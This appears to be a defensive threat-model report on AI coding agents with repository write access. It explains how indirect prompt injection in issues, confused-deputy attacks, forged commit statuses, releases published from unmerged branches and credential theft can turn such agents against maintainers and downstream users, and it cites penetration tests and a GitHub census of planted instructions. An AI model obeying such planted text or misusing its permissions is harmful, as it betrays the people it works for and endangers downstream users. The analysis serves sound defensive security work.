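# Threat model for AI coding agents that can change a repository

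## Coding agents, repositories and what a threat model is

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands and edit code over several steps. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. A developer describes a task in plain language, such as fixing a bug, and the agent looks through the files, tries a change, runs the tests and tries again if needed. It usually works in a repository, which stores a project's code and its history.

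A downstream user is a person or firm that runs or builds on code from a repository. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker alters software that downstream users already trust, which can harm many of them at once. Coding agents read text by strangers, such as bug reports and proposed changes, and many of them also have write permission, which is an unusual combination. Write permission is the authority to change a repository's contents, which can mean anything from pushing a side branch to publishing a release. An agent that can change customers' code might be the most valuable target of all, but this combination alone doesn't show that it is, because there are usually many steps between an agent's edit and a customer's machine.

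### From an edit to a release

An invented example makes the path easier to follow. Three maintainers (the people in charge of a repository) look after an open-source library that produces invoices, and 400 client firms have built it into their billing systems. One maintainer wants to correct how the library rounds sales tax. Her change normally travels like this:

| Step | What happens | Who normally approves |
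|---|---|---|
| Edit | She changes files in her own copy of the code | Nobody |
| Branch | She pushes the change to a branch, a parallel line of work that leaves the main code alone | Nobody, though pushing takes write permission; outsiders work in a separate copy, a "fork" |
| Pull request | She proposes the change to the project | Nobody; on a public repository, outsiders can usually propose changes too |
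| Review | Someone else reads the difference between old and new code | One or more people with write permission |
| Merge | The change joins the default branch, the project's main line | A maintainer, or an automatic rule once its conditions hold |
| Build | A machine tests the code and turns it into an installable package | Nobody, run by run; the maintainers set up the job earlier |
| Release | A new numbered version goes out to the client firms | A maintainer, or an automatic job with a publishing credential |

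GitHub, a site that hosts repositories, intends the default branch to hold only finished and approved work, according to its *Proposing changes to your work with pull requests*. Settings determine whether it does. *About protected branches* describes required review as an option that an administrator turns on for a given branch. The rule can require a certain number of approvals, or approval from a "code owner", the person responsible for the files in question. Administrators are exempt unless someone extends the rule to them. Unless another setting cancels stale approvals, a contributor can add to the change after a reviewer has approved it, and the approval still stands.

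Automated checks have a similar gap. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request has a tab for test results beside the line-by-line comparison, and a project can refuse to merge until the tests pass. But GitHub notes that any person or program with write permission can set the state of a check, unless the project accepts that check only from one named app. A passing check is therefore weaker evidence that the tests passed if whoever made the change also has write permission.

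The build matters because the machine that runs it may hold credentials. A CI (continuous integration) runner is the machine that automatically builds, tests or reviews code when something happens in a repository, often before the merge as well as after it. Microsoft (2026) describes GitHub's runners as mostly short-lived virtual machines. Depending on the configuration, a runner may receive cloud credentials, credentials for publishing packages, and a token, which is a usually short-lived credential that lets a program act on a repository with stated permissions. A program that obtains the publishing credentials could publish a package without a pull request.

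### Four places to put the agent

Many developers use a coding agent as an assistant in their own editor or terminal. Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* says such an agent can read files, edit code, run terminal commands and call external services. It runs on the developer's machine, with much of the developer's own access. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* warns that an agent that isn't isolated can make network requests, run commands and read all but three of the shell's environment variables, the named settings where developers often keep passwords and keys. The agent also inherits the existing weaknesses of the machine. Gumbley and Ryan's *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* points out that developers' machines were already a weak spot, since developers need elevated privileges and pull in components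 from many sources.

Approval prompts are meant to keep the assistant in check. According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, the agent in the Cursor editor can read and search without approval, but sensitive actions require it by default. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, works the same way in Manual mode, starting with read-only permissions and asking before it edits a file or runs a command that could modify the system. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode from 14 August 2026. In this mode, an automated check reviews actions in the developer's place. Anthropic's *Permission modes* identifies the check as a second model and lists auto mode as the built-in default for terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions in recent versions. Developers can switch back and organisations can turn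 auto mode off, but in late 2026 it isn't safe to assume that a person saw each command before it ran.

A cloud agent works without the developer in the session. According to GitHub, a developer assigns its Copilot cloud agent an issue (a bug report or request posted on the repository's page), and the agent works on the task, opens a pull request and then asks for a review. It reads the issue, the code, and comments from people with write access; GitHub withholds everyone else's comments. The agent can push to only one branch and cannot approve or merge its own pull request. The pull request stays a draft until a person takes it further, and the person who asked for the work cannot approve it either. A firewall restricts the agent's internet access.

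These limits are fairly tight, but the agent can still receive text written by strangers, because a maintainer may assign it an issue that a stranger wrote. In June 2026 GitHub also began to let the agent start without anyone assigning it a task. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) says the trigger can be a timer, a new issue or a new pull request. According to GitHub's *About automations*, these automations ignore events from users without write access by default, but a project can opt in to them.

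Other projects run the agent on their own CI runner. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes one such agent, which starts when someone mentions it in a comment or runs automatically on any repository event. It reads the issue or pull request and usually a copy of the code, and it uses permission to read and write the repository's contents, issues and pull requests. The GitHub app behind it has further permissions, including one to change workflow files, which tell the CI runner what to do. GitHub doesn't let customers accept only some of an app's permissions, so an organisation that wants to grant fewer has to create its own app. On issues and pull requests, only users with write access can start a run unless the project names exceptions. That check is on who started the run, so a maintainer who asks the agent to implement a stranger's feature request passes it, and the stranger's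 description becomes part of the task.

An agent on a CI runner doesn't need write permission. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the agent has read-only permissions by default, and a separate job performs any writes.

Write permission is easiest to overlook in a hosted review service, because reviewing sounds like a read-only job. CodeRabbit, for example, sells software that reads customers' pull requests and posts comments on them. The customer installs it as an app, either for selected repositories or for all current and future ones. In May 2026, CodeRabbit's page titled *GitHub* listed read and write access to code, commit statuses, issues and pull requests. A later version of the page adds write access to workflow files, because the company's agents can also repair a failing build if a customer asks. CodeRabbit says that an installation used only for reviews never uses the workflow permission.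 That is a fair point about ordinary operation, but it doesn't help much against theft, because anyone who steals the credential can still use the permission. The vendor also holds such permissions for many customers, unlike a single developer.

### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) sorts GitHub agents by role: labeling incoming issues, reviewing pull requests, running commands on a CI runner and writing code. It notes that agents in all of these roles commonly hold a GitHub token, and that any account can trigger many of these agents, for instance by opening an issue. The text of an issue therefore matters a great deal, because of what the harness does with it.

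When an agent picks up an issue, the harness builds one long text from the vendor's standing instructions, the project's instruction files (files such as AGENTS.md that the harness loads as trusted guidance), the developer's request and the issue, in that order. It later adds every file the agent opens and every command's output. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so the developer's request and a stranger's bug report reach it in the same form. The model then generates a continuation. If the continuation contains a tool call and the permissions allow it, the harness runs the call.

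In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads as part of its task, and the model follows them. For example, a bug report about tax rounding might contain an extra paragraph asking any agent that handles the report to make a further change in the payment code. A maintainer would find the paragraph odd, but the model receives both requests in ordinary language, a few hundred words apart, and may make both changes. The attacker needs access only to something the agent will read, not to the agent itself. Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* from jailbreaking, where an attacker directly coaxes a model into embarrassing output. In an injection, the user is typically a victim.

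Prompt injection resembles an older flaw, SQL injection, but the comparison is useful mainly for showing how the two differ. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a careless program passes them to the database, which runs them. Developers prevent this with a "parameterised" query, which sends the command and the user's text separately so that the database never runs the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this fix cannot be applied to language models, because they do not separate instructions from data and only predict the next token. Developers can wrap untrusted text in tags, train models to give priority to the real instructions, or scan for suspicious phrases. David C regards all of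 these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. They can make attacks less likely to succeed but do not remove the flaw, and he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fix it as completely as SQL injection.

Models don't follow every planted instruction, but they have no reliable barrier against them, and the same text can fail on one run and succeed on the next. A designer therefore can't rely on the model to enforce the trust boundary, which is the line between input a system may obey and input it may only treat as data. The harness can enforce this boundary in ordinary code. For example, if the harness provides no merge tool, text in an issue can't make the agent call one.

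### Borrowed authority, and what the attacker does with it

Security engineers have long called this arrangement a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. A stranger who files an issue on the invoicing library cannot push a branch there, but an agent that reads the issue may be able to. If the agent carries out the stranger's instructions with its owner's permissions, it is a hijacked agent.

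Whose agent becomes the deputy depends on the kind of text. As Nakibly and Babo point out, a project's maintainers write its README (the introductory page) and visitors' agents read it, so an attack placed there affects visitors. Anyone with an account can write issues, pull requests and comments, and the maintainers' own agents read them, which gives an outsider access to the maintainers' permissions.

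Engineers can fix a conventional confused deputy by making the program check on whose behalf it acts. But David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that damage estimates should assume the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use. This rule is pessimistic about any single attempt, but it seems about right for deciding which tools to give the agent, since an attacker with a free account can usually try again.

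The best-known account of which tool combinations are dangerous is Willison's "lethal trifecta". Willison argues that an agent is open to attack when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could be used to send the data out. His repository example is a GitHub connector that could read public issues, read private repositories and create pull requests. An attacker could plant text in an issue that makes the agent fetch private data and put it in a pull request, where the attacker can read it. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft.

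But that describes theft. To change code, an attacker needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and has write permission. The agent doesn't have to read anything secret, and the invoicing library is open source anyway. It doesn't need a hidden channel for sending anything out either, because the project's own releases deliver the altered code to the client firms. The extent of the harm depends on what the write permission covers. If the agent can write only to a side branch, a person still has to merge the change before any client firm is at risk, but an agent that can write to the default branch or publish releases can put those firms at risk on its own.

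Under the newer "Agents Rule of Two", which Microsoft recommends for agents in automated workflows, no workflow should combine all three of untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or secrets, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. Changing state includes editing code, which the trifecta leaves out. But an agent that reads strangers' issues and edits a public repository, with no access to secrets, has only two of the three properties, so the rule allows it unless the repository itself counts as a sensitive system. The repository of a library used in 400 billing systems probably should count as one.

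### The four questions, asked of the invoicing library

A threat model answers four questions about a system: what is worth protecting, who might attack it, by what path, and what stops them. Gumbley and Ryan urge teams to explicitly include coding assistants in their threat models. A threat model is useful mostly when it is specific, so the invented library needs a few more details.

The project's three maintainers have signed up for a hosted agent, which runs on the vendor's servers. Anyone can file an issue. When a maintainer puts a certain label on one, the agent reads the issue and the code, writes a change, pushes it to a side branch and opens a pull request. Its token allows these actions on this repository, but the agent cannot merge. The project requires one approving review before a merge, and a maintainer then publishes the release by hand.

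The most obvious thing to protect is the code that the 400 firms will install, because it determines what appears on their invoices and where their customers send money. The credentials come next: the agent's token, any keys the vendor holds, and the maintainers' right to publish. An attacker needs only a free account and a plausible bug report, though a more patient one might target the vendor, which also serves other projects.

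The path through the code runs from the issue to the label, the agent's input, the pull request, the merge and the release. An attacker can skip the last steps if the planted text gets the agent to reveal a credential. The attacker can then act directly, at a later time, with whatever permissions that credential carries.

The attack on the code could fail because a maintainer doesn't label the issue or because the model ignores the planted paragraph. The token's limits also keep the agent from changing the default branch directly. The last safeguard is the one required review. In a project with three maintainers, the reviewer may well be the same person who labelled the issue, unless the vendor prevents this, as GitHub does for its own cloud agent. That reviewer would already believe the bug is real and expect a fix.

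## What write permission reaches and what it is worth to an attacker

If the planted paragraph works on the invoicing library's agent, the agent first changes a copy of the code on the vendor's server. No client firm will ever run that copy, so how much the attacker gains depends on how far the change can spread beyond it, or on what the agent's credential allows.

### From the working copy to the client firms

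The working copy is the set of files the agent edits while it works. Changing it takes no write permission on the repository and harms nobody downstream by itself, but the agent bases its proposals on it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that IBM researchers ran in 2025 on a proprietary assistant that resolves GitHub issues. When an issue's error report didn't match the code, the assistant often relied on the report. The testers could plant a false report that led the assistant to edit its working copy until the code matched the invented fault. The altered working copy then influenced the fix that the assistant proposed.

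A change to the default branch affects more people than a change to another branch because everyone's later work starts from it. A bad line there affects the project's own developers straight away and the client firms at the next release.

A small edit to a build or workflow file can alter every package the project produces without changing the invoicing code. A reviewer looking for mistakes in tax rounding may not read a build script closely.

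Write permission can also expose the CI runner's secrets, such as publishing credentials. An attacker who copies one can leave the repository untouched. By default, GitHub withholds these secrets from runs triggered by an outsider's fork, but runs triggered from a branch inside the repository can receive them. An agent that can push a side branch may therefore have access to secrets that the stranger whose issue it reads does not.

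The client firms install releases and packages. A GitHub release is a numbered version with files to download. A package goes to a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, where other projects' build tools fetch it, often automatically. An attacker who can publish either one doesn't need the earlier steps.

The last asset is the client firms' machines. The library runs there with the billing system's permissions, so it can probably read customer records and bank details, and perhaps the firms' credentials. The IBM testers listed this kind of harm among an attacker's aims, describing a patch that does no immediate damage in the repository but creates a vulnerability in the projects that use it. They also listed patches that weaken the repository's own code, and leaks of confidential data.

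### GitHub's permissions, one at a time

A GitHub app, such as the one behind a hosted agent, starts with no permissions, and its developer chooses which to request. When the app acts on behalf of a user, its token allows only what both the app and that user are permitted to do. When it acts as itself, with an "installation" token, only the app's permissions count. An agent that uses an installation token can therefore do the same things whether a maintainer or a stranger wrote the text it is following.

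The central permission is "Contents". A token with write access to it can create or replace files, and an app needs that access to push code through Git, the program that manages the repository's history. GitHub requires the same access to merge a pull request, so the token's permissions alone can't explain why the invoicing library's agent can push a side branch but cannot merge. Either the vendor's harness offers no merge tool or the project's review rule blocks the merge. Someone who steals the token can bypass the harness, so only the review rule could stop them from merging.

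"Pull requests" write is weaker. It lets a token open a pull request, but opening one in a public repository also requires write access to the branch that holds the change. The permission alone can't add or merge code. It does seem to allow approval. In the bug report *PAT tokens unable to add to merge a PR with the merge queue*, the user mhemmings describes a token that could approve pull requests but couldn't set one to merge automatically until it also had "Contents" write. If a maintainer lends the agent a personal token, the agent approves in the maintainer's name. In a repository that requires one review, a hijacked agent could then provide that review for a stranger's pull request.

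Changing files in the directory where GitHub keeps workflow files requires the "workflows" permission in addition to "contents" write. In an undated forum post, *Control permissions does not allow adding workflow files*, a user reports that GitHub refused such a change from a workflow's built-in token, although the token could write both contents and actions. The requirement seems to apply to merging too. Aviator's *GitHub App permissions* explains that the company's merging software asks for this permission because it may otherwise fail to merge a pull request that changes files in the directory.

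This restriction is useful, but it covers only one directory. A workflow usually runs other files, such as build scripts and tests, and an agent with "Contents" write can change those. If the agent also has "Workflows" write, protecting the default branch doesn't help much. For a workflow that runs on every push, GitHub uses the workflow file from the pushed branch, so an altered job can run before anyone reviews it.

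According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for commit statuses*, "Commit statuses" write permission lets outside services mark a commit (a saved set of changes) as passing or failing, and a project can grant it without granting access to code. The sender chooses the label that identifies the reporting service, and the combined result uses only the latest report under each label. A hijacked agent could therefore report success under the test service's label after the real tests had failed. By itself this gains an attacker very little. It becomes dangerous in a project that requires passing tests but no human review, particularly if pull requests merge automatically once they meet the project's conditions. A project can prevent this by accepting the check only from one named app.

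GitHub has no separate permission for releases. Its *REST API endpoints for releases* lists write access to "Contents" as sufficient to create one. GitHub publishes the release immediately unless the request asks for a draft, and marks it as the latest version by default. A release can start from any branch or commit. As far as permissions go, a token that can push a side branch can therefore publish that branch as the newest version of the software without a merge. Many owners who give an agent write access so that it can open pull requests probably don't realise this.

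Publishing a package usually takes a separate credential. The npm and PyPI registries have their own accounts and tokens, and no GitHub permission gives direct access to them. For GitHub's own registry, GitHub Packages, *Managing your personal access tokens* lists access as a feature that the newer "fine-grained" personal tokens don't support yet. Anyone publishing there with a personal token must therefore use the older "classic" kind, which is harder to restrict. But many projects have an automatic job that publishes a package whenever a new release appears. In those projects, an agent with "Contents" write can publish indirectly by creating a release, although it never holds the registry's credential.

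### What a protected branch still blocks

By default, a GitHub branch protection rule only stops people from deleting the branch and from force pushing, which means overwriting its history. An administrator has to turn on every other protection, including required reviews and tests. Private repositories on the free plan can't use protected branches.

Once the default branch requires review, "Contents" write permission no longer allows a direct push to it, and a pull request can't be merged until enough people with write permission have approved it. An administrator can also restrict pushes to named people and apps, or lock the branch completely.

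Some of the remaining gaps are in the details of the rule. GitHub lets projects guard against stale approvals by requiring someone other than the last person who pushed to approve that push. But it considers it safer for projects worried about "hijacked" pull requests to cancel old approvals whenever the change is altered. If a reviewer asks for changes and then isn't available, anyone with write permission can dismiss the objection, unless the project has restricted who may do so. GitHub also counts a required test as passed if it was skipped.

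The rule also applies only to branches whose names match a pattern, so a rule for the default branch leaves an old release branch unprotected unless someone adds it. It doesn't cover tags, which tie version numbers to commits, although GitHub's newer "rulesets" can. Another optional protection requires a change to deploy successfully to a staging environment (a test copy of the live system) before it merges. This helps catch faults, but if the deployment comes before the review, unreviewed code runs on a machine that may hold real credentials.

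### Three cases of altered code

SolarWinds is the usual example of what altered code is worth to an attacker. The company sells Orion, software that monitors corporate networks. According to the timeline it published in January 2021, intruders were in its systems by September 2019 and began adding a backdoor to Orion in February 2020. They removed their tool from the build machines that June, but customers kept running the altered versions until the backdoor was discovered in December. SolarWinds told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it believed fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an altered version. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, the White House official leading the response, said the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. That is under one per cent of that 18,000 maximum, so the intruders seem to have used the update to get access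 to many organisations and then picked the ones they wanted.

The XZ backdoor took more patience and achieved less. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a compression library found on most Linux systems, and gradually became a maintainer. In February and March 2024, this person released two versions with a backdoor aimed at remote logins. Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that logins were using too much processor time and measured them at about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He published his findings on the oss-security mailing list on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release. The versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux, so XZ is evidence of how much effort an attacker thought this access was worth, but not of what it would have yielded.

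The third case, from September 2025, didn't begin with an AI agent. An attacker published altered versions of 18 npm packages, including chalk and debug, two small tools used by many JavaScript projects. The packages' maintainer, Josh Junon, said he had fallen for a phishing email that posed as npm support. Aikido Security, which raised the alarm, put the packages' combined downloads at more than two billion a week. The altered code tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments, and the bad versions were mostly removed within hours. By early tallies, the attacker took roughly a thousand dollars or less. That is very little for such wide reach, though an attacker who had gone after developers' credentials might have gained far more.

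All three cases show that altered code can spread widely, but none directly supports the claim about coding agents. The SolarWinds intruders controlled the build. CrowdStrike, a security firm that analysed their tool, found that it swapped a source file while the build was running, so a reviewer reading the repository would have seen nothing wrong. The XZ attacker was a maintainer, and a piece needed to activate the backdoor was in the release archives but not in the repository. The npm attacker gained control of a publishing account. None of these attacks required an outsider to get a bad pull request past a reviewer, which is what an attacker has to do with the invoicing library's agent.

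### The argument for "most valuable", premise by premise

The claim that an agent able to change customers' code is the most valuable target rests on four premises. One is that the changed code runs elsewhere, for people who trust it. This is true of the invoicing library and was true of Orion. But many repositories hold an internal dashboard or a personal website, where a change affects few people besides the owner. Even in a widely used library, a change reaches only those who install the new version. An agent with write permission is therefore worth roughly as much to an attacker as the software it can change.

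Another premise is that the altered code carries a legitimate author's name, which is usually true by the time of a release. The infected SolarWinds updates carried the company's own digital signature, so customers' computers accepted them as genuine. In the XZ case, Freund initially couldn't tell whether the committer was involved or had been hacked. The premise is weaker before a merge, because a coding agent's pull request often appears under a bot's name, and a careful reviewer may trust a bot less than a colleague. GitHub can require signed commits, including from bots, but a signature only shows which account or key produced the commit, not whose instructions the agent was following.

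Altered code tends to outlast a stolen token. The token stops working once its owner revokes it, but altered code stays in place until someone finds it and every user updates. The SolarWinds backdoor kept working for months after the intruders had cleaned up the build machines. However, a repository records every change, which makes altered code easier to trace than a copied file of customer data. How long altered code lasts depends heavily on how noticeable it is. The npm packages lasted hours and the XZ backdoor lasted weeks, and both were far more public than the code in most company repositories.

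The remaining premise, that the agent takes input from strangers, sets it apart from most other targets. It makes the attack easier, though it doesn't make the code more valuable. Jia Tan spent about a year and a half earning the right to publish, while the IBM testers assumed an attacker who could only read the code and open issues. The assistant they tested gave detailed feedback when an injection failed, so an attacker could practise on a personal repository before trying a valuable one. Maintainers read strangers' messages too, as the npm case shows, but a maintainer who has been fooled once may well recognise the next attempt. An agent won't remember the last attempt when it reads a reworded issue, unless its owner has given it a memory.

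A target's value to an attacker depends on how much the attacker gains by succeeding and how much effort success takes. The case for calling the agent the "most valuable" target is much stronger on effort than on gain.

### Other targets in the same project

An attacker interested in the invoicing library has other options, and most of them reach the client firms in fewer steps.

| Target | What it gives an attacker | What still stands in the way |
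|---|---|---|
| Agent that can only propose changes | A pull request from a tool the project already uses | Review, merge and release |
| Agent whose token has "Contents" write | The same, plus GitHub releases from unmerged code | Branch rules on the main line; separate registry credentials |
| Maintainer's account | Approvals, merges and releases, often with control of the rules themselves | Login checks, and a second reviewer if the project requires one |
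| Build system | Every package it produces, plus the secrets it holds | Someone rebuilding the package from source and comparing the two |
| Package-publishing credential | A new version on the registry within minutes | The registry's own checks, and users who wait before updating |
| Signing key | The ability to make any file look like the project's own | The attacker still has to deliver the file |
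| Read-only agent with cloud keys | Whatever the keys open, such as customer data or live servers | The limits on the keys |

The maintainer's account is the closest comparison, since an agent in a developer's editor may act with much of that developer's access. The full account is usually worth more to an attacker because an administrator can switch off the review rule, which an agent with only "Contents" write permission cannot do. This difference mostly disappears if the agent runs under an administrator's login.

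A stolen signing key has limited value on its own, because the attacker can make a file appear to come from the project but still has to get it onto someone's machine. The SolarWinds intruders didn't need to steal a key, because the company signed the altered software as part of its normal process. Releases are often signed automatically, so the build system may be a better target than the key.

The claim is hardest to defend when the comparison is with a read-only agent. Suppose one of the 400 client firms has an agent that reads its repository to answer support questions, and the agent's runner also holds a key to the firm's cloud account. The agent can't change the code, but the key may allow much more than reading. If planted text gets the agent to reveal the key, the attacker may be able to copy the customer database that afternoon. This would harm one firm instead of 400, but it doesn't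 depend on a reviewer's mistake or the next release. An attacker who wants that firm's data would sensibly choose this agent over the one that can edit the invoicing library.

### Proposing a change and publishing one

An agent that can only propose changes is worth less to an attacker than a credential that publishes directly. Suppose, for illustration, that a planted issue produces a harmful pull request one time in ten, and the reviewer misses the harm one time in twenty. The attacker then succeeds about once in 200 attempts, and a failed attempt may alert the maintainers, whereas a stolen publishing credential could work on the first day.

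The objection seems right for an agent that really can only propose changes. The usual reply, that proposals do get merged, is true but has limits. A project runs a coding agent because it wants to merge the agent's work, so its reviewers will approve many of the pull requests, and they are likely to read the hundredth less carefully than the first. Attempts also take little effort, so an attacker can make many of them. If one in 200 succeeded, planting the same issue in 1,000 projects would alter about five codebases. But most of those projects would have few downstream users, and an attacker who wants the invoicing library in particular can't make up for a careful reviewer by attacking 999 other projects.

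An agent meant only to propose changes may be able to do more. On GitHub, the permission that lets an agent push its side branch also lets it publish a release, so the limit often comes from the harness rather than the token. Agents also run near other credentials, such as a publishing key on a CI runner or a hosted vendor's access to many customers' repositories. The IBM assistant returned its fixes only as comments or pull requests for a developer to approve. But testers used a planted issue to take control of the container it ran in, and from there they could reach cloud storage with copies of other repositories that used the service. This gave them read access to those copies, not the ability to publish altered code, but it was still more than any single pull request would have given them, and the attack did not have to pass developer review.

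## Who could attack and who has been seen trying

Planting an issue, as the IBM testers did, is the easiest way to reach a coding agent, and a stranger can do it with a free account. But agents also read text and code from other people.

### Six starting positions

| Attacker | Starting access | Likely aim | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a free account | Can open issues and propose changes on public repositories | The agent's credentials, or a favourable verdict from it | A few minutes per attempt |
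| Contributor | A record of accepted changes, sometimes write permission | Code that gets little scrutiny | Months of useful work, or a stolen account |
| Repository owner | Full control of one repository | Visiting developers' machines, or a hosted agent's servers | Making something developers want to try |
| Author of a dependency | Code and documentation that other projects install | Credentials on the machines that install it | Writing a popular package, or taking one over |
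| Publisher of a plugin or tool | Code or instructions loaded into the editor or harness | Credentials, and control of the developer's machine | Getting the plugin listed and installed |
| Insider at the agent's vendor | The vendor's systems, perhaps including customers' tokens | Many customers' code at once | A job, and the risk of prosecution |

Opening a public issue often requires no special privileges, according to *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*. An attacker can also automate it. In March, Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, carried an advisory about "hackerbot-claw", an automated campaign that searched public repositories for badly configured workflows, ran its own code through them and stole credentials. SC Media counts at least half a dozen widely used projects among the victims, including ones from Microsoft and Datadog.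 The bot described itself as a security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It exploited weak workflows rather than coding agents, but a program that can open pull requests in bulk can also open issues in bulk.

A contributor has already had changes accepted and may have earned write permission. That permission is especially useful against agents because some harnesses, including the one behind GitHub's cloud agent, use it to decide whose comments to pass to the agent. Becoming a trusted contributor mainly takes time, as it did for Jia Tan, but an attacker can avoid the wait by stealing a contributor's account.

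A repository's owner can already change it and has no reason to trick an agent into doing so. An owner who attacks is more likely to target developers who visit the repository with their own agents. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN, a programme that looks for flaws in AI systems, in which a repository that looked clean put a visitor's coding agent and credentials at risk. Attacks by real owners seem rare. Nakibly and Babo checked the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories for hidden text and found attacks in four, two of which were renamed copies of the others. In one case, the project's own lead developer had added an instruction for visiting agents to buy a particular cryptocurrency. A further check of 250,000 new repositories found no attacks.

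A dependency's author can plant text in documentation that an agent reads, but running code is more direct, and many packages run code when someone installs them. An attacker whose code already runs on the machine has little need to manipulate the agent. Okta, which sells login software, describes a group that puts credential-stealing code into updates to widely used software and then attacks the firms that haven't replaced their stolen credentials.

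Attackers can combine both methods in plugins and tools. On 29 October 2026, malicious versions of the Claude Code extension were available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours, according to Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software*. They may have affected up to 5,000 users. The code collected information about developers' machines and tried to install a backdoor. In June, Pluto Security (2026) linked 58 extension versions on another marketplace, Open VSX, to a single campaign, although only 43 directly matched the malicious code it had seen. Some of the 58 had names related to Claude, Gemini and other AI products.

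Other tools attack through text alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers a study by Ox Security, a security vendor, of 542,207 open-source components, including "agent skills", which are packaged instructions that teach an agent a task. Of the skills that Ox flagged as suspicious, 26% contained injected or poisoned instructions. None of the flagged skills ran code on installation, so a scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss them.

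The nearest public case to an attack by a vendor's insider seems to be one in which the employee was a victim. In May 2026, attackers calling themselves TeamPCP used a malicious editor extension to take over a GitHub employee's device and copied roughly 3,800 of the company's internal repositories. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* notes that they reportedly offered the data for upwards of $50,000. GitHub assessed that the attack hadn't affected customers' repositories. A dishonest employee could start with the same access without having to take over a device.

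### Why the developer who starts the agent is usually a victim

In the invoicing library, the attack begins when a maintainer labels the planted issue. She can already push, merge and publish, so she would gain nothing by tricking her own agent. The attacker lacks those permissions and needs her to act. Eykholt and colleagues also allow for an owner who triggers a malicious issue in good faith. The developers of the assistant they tested had argued that anyone who tags an issue consents to whatever the agent then does. That argument fails if the issue contains instructions that aren't visible on the page to the person tagging it.

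Sometimes the person who starts an agent has a reason to misuse it, because doing so could give them access they didn't have before. A junior employee may be able to start an agent that has wider permissions than they do, especially if it uses a GitHub app's installation token, and could then trick it into using those permissions on their behalf. A customer could also use a hosted agent to attack the vendor's servers.

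The maintainer may lose a credential and her project's reputation. The vendor may lose control of a server that other customers also use. If altered code gets into a release, the 400 client firms and the people who pay their invoices are victims too. The firms didn't choose the agent, probably don't know it exists and can't check what it read.

### A census of hidden text on GitHub

Demonstrations show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone tries. To find out, Nakibly and Babo of the security company Radware carried out a census of hidden text on GitHub, with results as of November 2026. Issues and pull requests on GitHub can contain notes that don't appear on the finished page. Many projects use these notes to explain how to fill in a form. An agent usually receives the raw text, so it reads the hidden notes too.

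The census covers every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million in all. It adds about 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, to reach back to August 2025 and to include comments. Nakibly and Babo had first tried searching one month of text for suspicious phrases, but 116 of the 123 candidates were false alarms, mostly ordinary English or people discussing prompt injection. They therefore looked for hidden text of any wording and narrowed it down in stages:

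| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments scanned | 142,716,078 |
| Hidden text present, not counting routine notes left by bots | 4,902,477 |
| A fast language model suspects text aimed at an AI agent | 34,448 |
| A stronger model, given more context, keeps the item | 13,141 |
| The text isn't just a copy of the project's own form | 5,251 |
| Human reviewers confirm that it addresses an AI agent | 2,281 |
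| Human reviewers judge it to be an attack | 43 |

GitHub copies a project's template into each new issue or pull request, so without the check for template text, the census would have counted thousands of the projects' own notes as written by outsiders.

The reviewers then read each of the 5,251 remaining items in full and checked the repository and sometimes its code. They counted an item as an attack if it was meant to make someone else's agent act against that party's interests, whoever wrote it. They left out owners testing their own agents, harmless probes that were recognisably tests, and attacks on workflows that involved no agent. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of these items as attacks. The human reviewers upheld 32 of those and found another 11 among items that the model had put in a milder category. A second reviewer independently labelled a sample of 243 items that included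 all 43 attacks.

Forty-three attacks is about one in 3.3 million items. Hidden text aimed at agents for any purpose is much more common, at 16 per million items. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) measured a similar rate on the open web, about 13 per million pages. But only 2% of the hidden text on GitHub was hostile. Some of the rest was meant to set the language or tone of an AI reviewer's comments, and some was meant to make agents leave part of a form to a human. The largest share, 67%, came from projects coordinating their own agents.

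### Whom the 43 attacks aimed at, and what they wanted

Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a specific agent that the project ran. Seventeen addressed agents that sort and label incoming issues, five addressed agents on a CI runner, and two addressed code-review agents. The other 19 addressed any agent that read the item.

Nineteen of the 43 targeted repositories belong to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the search software company Elastic. The attacks on these repositories overlap heavily with the attacks on specific agents, with 18 in both groups. Nine attacks named the agent's real tools or output fields, which suggests the attacker had read the project's workflow files first.

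Nakibly and Babo sort the attacks by goal:

- Nineteen (44%) tried to steal the agent's secrets, usually by getting it to reveal the credentials available where it ran.
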